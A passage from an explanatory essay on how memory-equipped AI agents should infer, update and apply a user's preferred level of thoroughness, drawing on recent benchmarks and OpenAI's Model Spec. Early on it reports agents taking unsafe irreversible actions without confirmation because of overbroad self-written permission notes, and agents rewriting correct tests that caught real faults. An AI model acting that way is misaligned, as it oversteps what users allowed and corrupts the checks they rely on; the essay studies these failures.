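The notes affect some models far more than others, and they barely affect the strongest, Fable 5. With notes, each model's rate on everyday-life tasks was within 9 percentage points of its rate on coding tasks, even though every note came from a coding chore. The agents behaved as if the task-type effect in the calculation above were close to zero.

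Most models acted unsafely less often with transcripts than with notes. After a request for speed, notes led to 1.4 to 4.2 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts of the same sessions, and GPT-5.6 with a transcript acted unsafely about as often as it did without memory. But the advantage depended on the task. In 47 of the 200 confirmation scenarios, the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. In these scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory, and both Opus models acted unsafely slightly more often with transcripts than with notes. Liang and colleagues say their experiments don't explain why.

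In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers vary when it replies ten times to the same open question. The question fell in the same general category as a preference from the user's history, but in a different scenario. Giving the model the whole history barely changed the variety. Five memory systems lowered it by an average of 34.7% compared with the full history. One of the five, which only retrieves old sessions without rewriting them, still lowered the variety by about 23% compared with no memory. So part of the narrowing probably comes from showing the model the relevant episode without the rest of the user's history.

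### Why narrow notes still carried over

The obvious remedy is for the agent to write narrower notes, since on average they are much broader than the users' instructions. Liang and colleagues rated 599 permission notes on a scale from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting others). The median rating was 1 for the users' instructions and 3 for the notes.

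Narrower notes were only slightly safer. Notes rated 2 or below led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of episodes, compared with 86.0% for notes rated 4. GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, but the notes still affected its behaviour in most settings.

One possible explanation is read-time overgeneralization, in which the agent sees one remembered episode, infers what kind of person the user is, and acts on that inference in a situation the note doesn't cover. Some of these notes were also narrow only by comparison, since a rating of 2 is still broader than the typical instruction. The surviving examples suggest another reason. One Opus 4.7 note quoted the user, "you don't need to confirm with me on this", and recorded that this was about deleting a scheduled job. But the note opened with a general rule against asking for confirmation on irreversible actions, and the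 agent followed that rule.

The scope field in the previous section's longer note on the April comparison is useful, but its wording alone doesn't show whether the agent will follow it. To find out, someone has to give the agent a contract review and see how much it delivers.

Other information about the user didn't reliably weaken the effect. When the memory file already held a profile with harmless interests such as gardening, the rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 changed by at most 5 percentage points. A profile about twice as long lowered Sonnet 4.6's average from 80% to 53% because the model wrote fewer standing rules, though the ones it wrote were as harmful as before.

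The same pattern appeared with procedures. Agents that had learned to update outdated software tests later rewrote correct tests that were catching real faults.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they scripted the earlier sessions, wrote the high-stakes scenarios themselves, and designed the experiments so that every later task lay outside the scope of the memory. The results therefore show that the failure can happen and how prone different models are to it, but not how often it happens in deployment. Five of the six models come from one company, and the software loaded a single short memory automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have to find the relevant note among hundreds.

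The experiments are also limited as evidence about target levels, because every later task lay outside the memory's scope and ignoring the memory was always right. They measure how much worse an agent does with memory than without it, so an agent that never remembered anything would show no harm, even though it would give the manager a five-page comparison every month.

### Irrelevant memories in conversation

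Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, looked for a milder form of the problem in chat assistants. Their 1,700 test questions are based on the long conversation histories of 20 users. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's history, some invite the assistant to agree with a false or one-sided claim, and some are different questions on one theme that shouldn't all get the same answer. The researchers combined six models with four memory systems and compared each pairing with the same model without memory. Memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. The scores for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, are typical:

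| Memory system | Questions unrelated to the user | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9 | 83.1 |
| Simple retrieval of past text | 77.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.3 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 40.5 |

The comparison is slightly biased against the memory systems, because an assistant that knows nothing about a user can't mention the user's hobbies where they are irrelevant. Comparing the memory systems with each other is more informative, and the more elaborate ones, which summarise the user or build a persona, did worse than plain retrieval.

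Hu and colleagues found two causes. The memory systems returned memories even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering by similarity wouldn't fully solve this, because when questions were designed to look related to the user's interests, the memories MemU retrieved were about 80% similar to the question and still misleading. Similarly, the manager's request to "review the contract with the packaging supplier" shares most of its vocabulary with a note about packaging supplier comparisons, so a search would probably rank that note near the top.

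In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with a list of memories placed directly in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. In 200 cases, a memory from one area of life was irrelevant to a question about another. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer, but the memories contained the user's beliefs. The remaining 100 were controls in which a good answer needed the memory. The table shows failure rates for four of the models and the median of all 18.

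| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Deferred to a stored belief | Failed to use a helpful memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The first two columns overstate how often a user would notice a problem. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find cases where models failed, and they counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad. If the three replies are independent, a model that fails 53% of cases on this measure could give a bad reply as little as 22% of the time, since 1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53.

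The study's controls show that filtering out irrelevant memories can also block helpful ones. When the researchers raised the similarity threshold for letting memories through from 0 to 60%, the average failure rate on irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but the failure rate on helpful ones rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model select the memories worked better, cutting the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% while failures on helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%.

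Neither benchmark includes a preference about how thorough a piece of work should be, and neither lets the model use tools. Both mostly concern facts and beliefs, which an assistant can mention or leave out. A target level is harder to leave out because the agent has to stop somewhere, and a remembered "half a page" could influence where it stops without appearing in the text.

### One preference in two situations

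A fairer test would include both cases where the agent should use the preference and cases where it shouldn't. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of such cases. The two cases in each pair have the same preference and the same request, and differ only in circumstances, such as how much time is available or whom the answer is for. The preference remains true in both cases but should guide the answer in only one.

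Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered both halves of each pair. They used the preference in both answers in 71% to 92% of pairs, but both answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs.

In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version, the credit on the user's wristband covers only the coffee from the urn. When Opus 5 chose from four ready-made replies, it correctly picked the ordinary coffee. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Across the benchmark, models did much better with ready-made replies, getting both halves right in up to 66.4% of pairs. They can often recognise that a preference doesn't fit, then, and still follow it when they write. (The scoring is strict, since even implicit use of the preference in the wrong half counts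 as a failure, and a single model did the judging.)

*BenchPreS* (2026) found a similar pattern with stored user profiles. Models that applied more of the appropriate preferences also applied more of the inappropriate ones, as if a single setting controlled both. If an agent uses one setting for every kind of task, turning it down to protect the contract review makes the next supplier comparison worse.

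It is also hard to learn from the history which preference belongs to which context. *CUPID* (2025) gave ten models past sessions in which users gradually revealed such preferences through feedback. When the models inferred what the user would want in a new session, less than half of what they inferred was right, and they found less than 65% of what they should have. Those models are now more than a year old, but the *PairPref* results suggest that the difficulty remains.

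### People with stable standards

The evidence so far favours applying a level only to the kind of task where the agent learned it. But some people want much the same standard for everything, and an agent that starts from the default level for each new kind of task makes them repeat themselves. If the manager wants every figure checked in comparisons, contract reviews, budgets and travel plans, she has to give such an agent the same correction four times.

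Psychologists have studied a similar trait called maximizing, the tendency to look for the best option instead of a satisfactory one. In *Maximizing Without Borders*, Kokkoris (2019) asked people how much they want the best choice in 29 areas, from bottled water to employers. In the larger of his two studies, with 227 people in Austria, the general tendency correlated at 0.41 with the average across all the areas. The correlation was weaker for services and experiences (0.25) than for consumer goods (0.38) or life decisions (0.40).

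A correlation of 0.41 is respectable, but it is with an average of 29 answers, and an agent usually has to predict just one. The reliability that Kokkoris reports for the 29 answers, 0.87, implies an average correlation of roughly 0.19 between pairs of them. The illustrative inputs at the start of this section give a similar correlation, 1/6 or about 0.17, between two single jobs of different kinds. So those inputs weren't unreasonable, at least for what people say they want when choosing for themselves.

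Moyano-Díaz and Mendoza-Llanos (2021), in *Yes! Maximizers Maximize Almost Everything*, repeated the exercise with 343 adults in Chile and added health and finance. Maximizers scored higher than satisficers in all five domains, but only by 0.27 to 0.43 standard deviations, while the gap between health and services was 1.11. Satisficers choosing a doctor or a clinic averaged 5.04 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.28 for maximizers buying consumer goods. An agent may therefore learn more about how ambitious the manager's goal is from knowing that she wants a contract reviewed than from knowing that she is easily satisfied.

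Preferences about how an agent should behave may be steadier than this. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four simulated users 14 preferences each, such as how much the agent should explain and when it should ask for confirmation. Of these 56 preferences, 18 differed between work and private life, so an agent that copied every setting from one to the other would be right 68% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers based the users on characters in two television comedies and filled in settings where the scripts gave no evidence.

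The same study shows that current memory systems don't use this stability well. Over 99 sessions with each user, systems that retrieve past exchanges chose the right setting no more often than an agent without memory. Agents that kept their notes in files did better, but they also applied preferences where they didn't belong. Li and colleagues note that an agent can complete every task correctly and still wear its user down with repeated questions and needless confirmations.

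A history that covers several kinds of task helps to identify people who are consistent across them. Suppose the manager's past work covers four kinds of task, and she wanted about 3 points less than other people in every one. Such close agreement would be unlikely if her task-type effects had a standard deviation of 2, so the agent should conclude that they vary less than that. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the multiplier for a contract review rises from 0.49 to 1/(1 + 0.25/4 + 1/20) = 0.90. Twenty comparisons from a single kind of task could not justify this increase, however closely they agreed.

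She may also be consistent about some parts of the level and not others. A manager who insists on correct prices in a comparison will probably insist on correct figures in a contract review, since an error is equally embarrassing in both. Her preference for half a page probably carries over less well, because it depends on having only ten minutes to read before a meeting, and she may set aside a whole afternoon for the contract.

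## Noticing that a past level no longer holds

The manager's cut to the supplier comparison in April still applies when she asks for another one in October, but it is six months old. She may still want half a page, or the agent may be relying on a stale inference, a conclusion about her that was once right but no longer holds.

### Why a level changes

A past level often stops holding because the principal's circumstances have changed. The meeting that made the manager want half a page is over, and she has a free week to read. A budget cut rules out the paid market data that a thorough comparison needs. A promotion changes what she uses the work for. As head of procurement, she may want less detail because her staff now handle it, or more because she now signs the contracts. News of a promotion is therefore good evidence that her level has changed, but poor evidence of whether it rose or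 fell.

People also get better at their work. After a year of buying packaging, the manager can skip the paragraph on grades of cardboard, but she notices when a price leaves out delivery. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied how a program infers someone's preferences while that person is still learning. A simulated person moved around a small grid, and the program had to work out how much the person valued two rewards. It began by giving each of 25 possible answers a probability of 4%. When it wrongly assumed that the person's behaviour wasn't changing, it still gave the right answer a probability barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations, and the earliest demonstrations misled it most.

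Allowing for learning usually helped, even when the program got the details of that learning wrong. The result comes from a toy problem with simulated learners, but it suggests that an agent should give less weight to requests from a principal's first weeks in a new job or with a new tool.

Giles and Chan also found cases where a learner revealed more than an expert, because a change in behaviour is itself a clue. Suppose the agent once includes contract terms that the manager didn't ask for, and she asks for them every month afterwards. The agent can learn more from that change than from a long series of identical requests.

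### How standards follow results

A level can move even if nothing in the principal's job changes. Simon proposed that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He called this a "vague principle" and left the formula open. Wall uses an exponentially weighted moving average, which for a level of quality would be

new level = *α* × latest result + (1 − *α*) × old level,

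where *α*, between 0 and 1, is how quickly the person adjusts.

Suppose the manager is content with a comparison that covers 80% of the suppliers in a market. An upgrade then lets her agent cover 95% every month. With *α* = 0.5, her level rises to 87.5% after the first new comparison, 91.3% after the second and 93.1% after the third. If the agent then covers only 90%, she is disappointed, though the same result would have pleased her in spring. A memory note that reads "80% of suppliers is plenty" was accurate when the agent wrote it but is now out of date.

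The formula has an odd consequence. If the latest result equals the old level, the level doesn't move, so an agent that remembers 80% and delivers exactly 80% keeps its own note accurate. An agent that delivers more than she wants for a few months teaches her to expect it. (She may also see what a colleague's agent produces, which the formula ignores.)

Wall applies the average to improvements rather than to results. If the manager expected no improvement before the upgrade, then after the jump of 15 points she would expect another 7.5 next month, although only 5 remain. Both versions describe people searching on their own behalf, so these numbers only illustrate how a level could change.

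Simon also thought that some people, especially persistent ones, respond to difficulty by searching more widely instead of lowering their standards. So a run of thin comparisons doesn't show that the manager now wants thin comparisons.

### Ageing the estimate

When the agent has heard nothing about a change, it can move its estimate back towards the default. HabitusMem's equation did this in a single step, with a 20% chance of a reset. Now suppose the manager's level has a 10% chance each month of being reset to the default distribution. The chance of no reset in six months is 0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.53, so the probability of level 1 becomes 0.53 × 0.77 + 0.47 × 0.3 = 0.55.

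| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April, after the cut | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| October, six months later | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| The following April | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Default | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Half a page is still the best guess in October, but new evidence changes it more easily. With the October figures, her request for a comparison "with the contract terms" makes level 2 almost twice as probable as level 1. Without ageing, level 1 would still be slightly more probable.

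A single reset rate for all preferences is crude, though. "Half a page, I'm presenting in ten minutes" applies for ten minutes, while "check every price" may apply for her whole career. At a rate of 10% a month, the agent would give either preference a 28% chance of not having been reset after a year. At 1% a month, the chance would be 89%, which is more sensible for the price checks but far too high for the half-page limit.

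Preferences also tend to change around events rather than at a steady rate. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before a new experience they had planned, participants named six preferences it might affect and rated each on a seven-point scale, then rated the same six again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, which was the criterion for a change in preferences.

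If we borrow that figure for the manager, one event lowers the probability of level 1 from 0.77 to 0.69, about as much as two months of steady ageing. A quiet half-year barely lowers it at all. Several preferences moved together in these cases, so an agent that finds one outdated preference has reason to check related ones. (The figure is only a rough guide. The study covered everyday matters such as food and daily rhythms as well as work style, and some of the movement may be people rating themselves inconsistently.)

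Other preferences fade gradually or flare up briefly. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, built 200 user histories from more than a million real social-media interactions, each covering 30 days. They classified 1,554 of the interests that appeared in them:

- 77% kept returning.
- 13% faded.
- 8% were growing into a new focus.
- About 1% were short bursts.

An agent that used one decay rate for all of these would forget the lasting interests too quickly or hold on to the bursts for too long. The 13% that faded within a month is close to the 10% assumed above, but interest in a topic on social media probably fades faster than a manager's standards for her work.

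### Changes that nobody announces

Often the agent has heard about the change, but not as a correction. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict: a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without openly contradicting it. They distinguish two types:

- In a co-referential conflict, both remarks are about the same attribute of the person. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.
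- In a propagated conflict, the new remark is about something else, and the old memory fails as a consequence. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg.

Changes in target level probably have to be inferred from other news more often than they are stated directly, since people mention a promotion or a new client without saying what it means for the length of a report.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, which language models drafted and experts reviewed. In each, the two remarks are far apart in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. Chao and colleagues ask the system directly whether the old memory still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). They also make a request that wrongly assumes it does ("since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). Finally, they make an ordinary request that mentions neither remark, such as asking for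 a commute plan for the week.

Each cell shows two percentages of correct responses, first for co-referential conflicts and then for propagated ones. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
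| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing model in the study, at 55.2%, though the study dates from May 2026 and doesn't include models released since. Of the three probes, the ordinary request is closest to the manager's case, because she will ask for her next comparison without first asking what the agent remembers about her. The direct question can be a misleading guide to how a model handles ordinary requests. Qwen recognised 76% of the outdated memories when asked, but acted on the change in only 39% of ordinary requests.

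Even when LightMem retrieved the newer remark, which it did for 67.8% of the ordinary requests, 78.6% of its responses were wrong. The problem started when LightMem stored the remark. In 60.5% of cases, the outdated memory was among the three entries it recalled at that point, but it flagged only 3.3% of those outdated memories as needing an update.

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks older memories when a new remark arrives. A language model reviews those the remark might affect, including ones on other subjects, and decides whether each is still valid, stale, replaced or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better answers to the direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. Evidently, an agent can label a memory as stale and still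 not work out what to do differently.

*HorizonBench* tests whether models can track changes in how a user wants an assistant to respond. For example, one simulated user likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks without saying so. The models had to choose which of five replies suited the user now. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 25 models, answering 52.8% of 4,245 questions correctly. When the models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the reply that matched the old one 29.2% of the time on average, modestly above the 25% expected if their errors had been evenly spread. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty had other causes.

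A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of unstated changes. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations, and the models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. A keyword search of the history found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from a random draw of the same size. Someone who talks about becoming chief executive, for example, doesn't use the same words as a later question about being respected or liked.

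Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants stop using a short-term preference once it has expired. The best system, GPT-5.5 with notes it had written, relied on the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. The same model did so in 51.4% of cases with Mem0, which retrieves short stored facts, and coding agents that searched the raw records did so in 37% to 40%. In typical failures, the assistant built its whole answer around an expired interest, such as planning a cruise.

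*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models and memory agents often reuse invalid memories. Its score is the share of current facts that an answer uses, minus a penalty for using outdated ones. If a question involves three current facts and one outdated fact, an answer that uses all four scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. That would be too high if the outdated fact were the target level, because following an outdated "half a page" spoils the whole document, whatever else the agent remembered correctly.

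### Quick drafts that now go to a regulator

These benchmarks mostly cover facts, interests and styles of reply, so this example concerns a target level. An engineer at a medical-device company has had her agent write up equipment faults since January. She wanted quick drafts of a few lines each, and a dozen of her reactions support this. In September, while asking about a file format, she mentions that the write-ups now go to the regulator, but she doesn't say how thorough they should be.

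Suppose the agent's probabilities were 0.80 for a quick draft, 0.15 for a checked report and 0.05 for an exhaustive one. If the default is the same as the manager's, a month of ageing at 10% lowers the first figure only to 0.75, and no amount of ageing takes it below 0.3. Her remark is much stronger evidence because it also indicates the direction of the change. Say there is a 90% chance that the new reader has reset her level, and that people who write for regulators want the three levels with probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The probability of a quick draft is then 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. The other two rise to 0.42 and 0.455. (All these inputs are illustrative.)

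If she now writes "please write up last week's faults", the agent should check each claim against the equipment logs. The false-premise probe applies less well here. Someone with a broken leg can't cycle to work, but an engineer can still want a quick draft of a document that will go to a regulator, perhaps because the compliance team rewrites it. If she asks for "the usual quick draft", the agent should write one and note in it that the details haven't been checked.

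The change also applies only to work that goes to the regulator, so she probably still wants messages to colleagues quickly. If the regulator's form allows only one page, she needs more checking but no extra length.

A search in October for past fault reports would find twelve requests for quick drafts, but it could easily miss the September remark, which is in a conversation about file formats. The agent has its best chance of connecting the remark to those requests when she makes it, which is when CUPMem tries to do this.

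### Keeping a record of the change

Once the agent has noticed the change, it could overwrite the old note. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a system that keeps a record of the transition alongside its ordinary facts. For the engineer, the record might read:

- Old state: quick drafts of fault reports, a few lines each.
- New state: fault reports that someone could file, with every claim checked (inferred).
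- Reason: the reports now go to the regulator.
- Valid from: 14 September 2026.

The reason for the change is worth storing because it shows when the new level might end. If the regulator stops requiring the reports next year, the agent can go back to quick drafts, provided retention rules let it keep the old state. A status field that only marks the old preference as superseded wouldn't include this information.

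On PersonaMem, the original version of the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, the system beat every rival memory system on overall accuracy by 1.8 to 4.8 points, with both models and both lengths of history. Leaving out the transition records lowered the score each time. But the advantage mostly disappears on questions about the user's latest preference, which are the most similar to asking about a current target level. With the longer histories, the system scored 56.8% using the smaller model, against 56.6% for plain retrieval, and 69.2% using the larger one, against 70.5% for the best rival. It led by about 5 points on questions that require applying a preference to a new situation. Transition records may therefore help more with using a changed preference than with identifying it.

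The system collects possible updates in a buffer and checks for a shift only when the buffer is full, so that a single ambiguous message isn't treated as a shift. The engineer mentioned the regulator once, so the agent could keep writing quick drafts while her remark is still in the buffer.

### One atypical request

An agent that revises its stored standard after every remark makes the opposite error. Suppose the purchasing manager has insisted for three years that her agent check every price, and one Friday she writes "rough numbers are fine, don't check them". The agent should do as she asks that day. But if it also deletes the price-checking standard from memory, Monday's comparison will contain unchecked prices, and she may not notice.

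Suppose there was a 2% chance that she had dropped the standard, and that such a request is ten times as likely if she has. One request moves the odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of only 0.17. A second raises it to 0.67 and a third to 0.95, assuming the requests are independent. If she adds "I'm boarding a plane", even the first request is very weak evidence that she has dropped the standard.

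An agent that tracks her standard with the moving average, again with *α* = 0.5, reacts much faster. On a scale from 0 to 10, one request for a 2 lowers its estimate from 9 to 5.5. The agent might then check about half the prices on Monday, which she has never wanted. It can avoid this compromise by keeping separate probabilities for "still wants every price checked" and "no longer does".

How much repetition an agent should require depends on how often it hears from the principal. In building their user histories, Jiang and colleagues treated isolated contradictions as noise. They accepted a long-term preference from explicit evidence only if it had at least 20 points of support, with one point for each explicit action, such as a like or a save. That threshold is workable for users with over 4,000 interactions a month. But if the manager reacts to one comparison a month, her agent would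 need 20 months to accept that she had changed her mind.

*STALE* can't show whether an agent discards memories too readily, because all 400 scenarios contain a change that the agent is supposed to detect. Some of these changes are debatable. In one example, a user who has settled into life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on holiday in Arizona could have sent the same message.

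## Choosing how far to go on the current request

By October, the agent estimates a 0.55 probability that the manager wants half a page (level 1) for her next supplier comparison, 0.35 that she wants a checked comparison (level 2) and 0.10 that she wants an exhaustive study (level 3). It bases these figures on her past reactions, adjusted for the six months that have passed. The most probable level isn't always the best one to deliver, and the agent shouldn't use the estimate for anything her request already settles.

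### The order of authority

The agent has four sources to go on. When they conflict, it should follow the one higher on this list:

1. what the principal wrote in the current request
2. the context of the request, such as its audience and deadline
3. relevant history
4. the default level

A target level consists of several requirements, so the agent has to apply the order to each one separately. Suppose she writes "half a page on packaging suppliers for tomorrow's board meeting".

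| Requirement | Source that settles it | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Request | Writes half a page |
| Background | Context: board members don't know the suppliers | Adds a few words on who each one is |
| Checking | History: she has always wanted prices checked | Checks every price |
| Number of suppliers | Default | Covers the main ones |

The request comes first because she chose the words herself and they are certainly about this task. The context comes second because it belongs to the same occasion, but she may not have meant it as an instruction. Her history comes third because it concerns other occasions, and the default level comes last because it concerns other people.

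History can still help the agent understand the request. If the principal has asked for "a quick look" three times and wanted a second page each time, she probably means about two pages by it. But if she asks for half a page, two pages would be wrong whatever she wanted before.

### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision adds several pages about context, which the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises as instructions to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override details of the request.

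OpenAI also limits how far a model should go in inferring unstated wishes. In a passage that Zvi quotes, it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, but it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to information they lack, and share that information where appropriate, without treating its prediction as a decision the user has already made. For example, an agent might think the manager would want delivery times if she knew how many shipments were late last month. It should then tell her about the late shipments rather than start a study of logistics based on that guess.

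Standing instructions need more care, because the principal gave them with later requests in mind. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order it if they do. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking. According to Zvi, it should also skip the question if the user acknowledges the old instruction while asking for the cake, since later instructions override earlier ones of equal authority. (He would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly than this.)

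The same reasoning applies to the manager's standing instruction to check every price. If she says "Rough numbers are fine, don't check them," she has made an explicit exception, and the agent should follow it. If she only says "Quickly, please," she may not have been thinking of the prices, so the agent should keep checking them and save time elsewhere. If it can't check every price and still finish quickly, it should ask her which matters more.

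The agent chooses how far to go within limits that other people set. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developers. If the company that runs the manager's agent caps spending on data at $50 a task, she can't lift the cap by asking for an exhaustive study.

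Infobae reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules because it wants style to follow each user's preferences, as shown by their feedback and context. This leaves more for the model to infer, but OpenAI doesn't want it to infer everything. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view. By analogy, the manager's preference for short documents may justify a shorter contract review, but not leaving out a serious problem.

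Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is its constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to unstated standards. Zvi thinks the two companies' approaches differ because OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

The Spec's examples show how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company acknowledges that current models don't yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

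### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose the manager writes only "compare packaging suppliers", so that the agent has to rely on its estimate. To choose a level, it also needs to know how much each kind of mistake would cost her. Let one unit of cost be ten minutes of her time. Say that each level too low costs 4 units, because she has to chase the missing information, and each level too high costs 2, because she has more to read. (These costs are illustrative too.) The expected costs are:

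- Level 1: 0.35 × 4 + 0.10 × 8 = 2.2
- Level 2: 0.55 × 2 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.5
- Level 3: 0.55 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 = 2.9

Level 2 is the best choice, although level 1 is more likely to be what she wants.

A simple rule gives the same answer. Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that she wants level *k* or less. Going one level above *k* saves 4 if she wanted more than *k*, and costs 2 if she didn't. The agent should therefore go higher as long as

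4 × (1 − *F*(*k*)) > 2 × *F*(*k*), which is the same as *F*(*k*) < 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3.

The agent stops at the lowest level where *F* reaches 2/3, called the two-thirds quantile. Here *F*(1) is 0.55 and *F*(2) is 0.90, so the agent stops at level 2. In general, the threshold is the loss from stopping one level short divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from going one level too far. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the agent doesn't need to know how much the manager's time is worth in money.

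The rule assumes that each further level the agent misses by is as bad as the last. If half a page would be a nuisance to someone who wanted level 2 but a disaster for someone who wanted level 3, the agent has to calculate the expected loss directly.

Adjusting the estimate for its age can change the decision. In April, just after the manager cut the comparison, the probability of level 1 was 0.77. Half a page was the best choice because that probability was above 2/3, and its expected loss was 0.92, against 1.58 for level 2. At a reset rate of 10% a month, the probability falls below 2/3 in the third month, and the agent starts sending her longer comparisons even though she has done nothing to prompt the change. The reset rate was a guess, so an agent shouldn't make this switch without telling her.

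### Side effects and permission

Extra work sometimes does more harm than wasting the reader's time. Suppose that to produce anything above half a page, the agent tidies the company's shared supplier list, which can break other people's spreadsheets. If each excess level now costs 8, the threshold drops to 4/(4 + 8) = 1/3 and level 1 becomes the best choice. Its expected cost is still 2.2, while level 2 now costs 4.8 and level 3 costs 11.6. (The switch happens once an excess level costs more than about 3.3.)

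The extra penalty comes from editing the shared list, though, not from the length of the comparison. If the agent can work on its own copy, the penalty for an excess level returns to 2, and level 2 is best again. So before settling for less work, the agent should look for a way to do the same work without the side effects.

A high target level doesn't give the agent permission for those side effects either. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from before the October revision, explains that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Zvi reports that users can now explicitly override the principle on side effects, which previously only OpenAI could do. But if an agent only infers from twenty old requests that its principal likes thorough work, she hasn't explicitly overridden the principle.

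Even when a user explicitly asks an assistant to go as far as it can, there are limits. In another of the Spec's examples that Clubic describes, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. ChatGPT must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay, rather than invent a death in the family.

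An agent can also agree on limits before it starts. In OpenAI's example of booking a business trip to London, ChatGPT should propose terms that include a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. The manager's agent could likewise propose a data budget and a list of sources for an exhaustive study. If she rules out contact with suppliers, it can't ask another agent to request the quotes, because OpenAI also tells models not to get around prohibitions by delegating.

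### Asking first

If the agent asks the manager which level she wants and she answers clearly, it can deliver exactly that. Asking avoids an expected loss of 1.5 units, or 15 minutes of her time, so it is worthwhile if it takes her less than that. Where excess work has side effects, the best choice without asking has an expected loss of 2.2 units, so asking is worthwhile if it takes her less than 22 minutes.

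The value depends on what the agent asks. Suppose it has room for one yes-or-no question:

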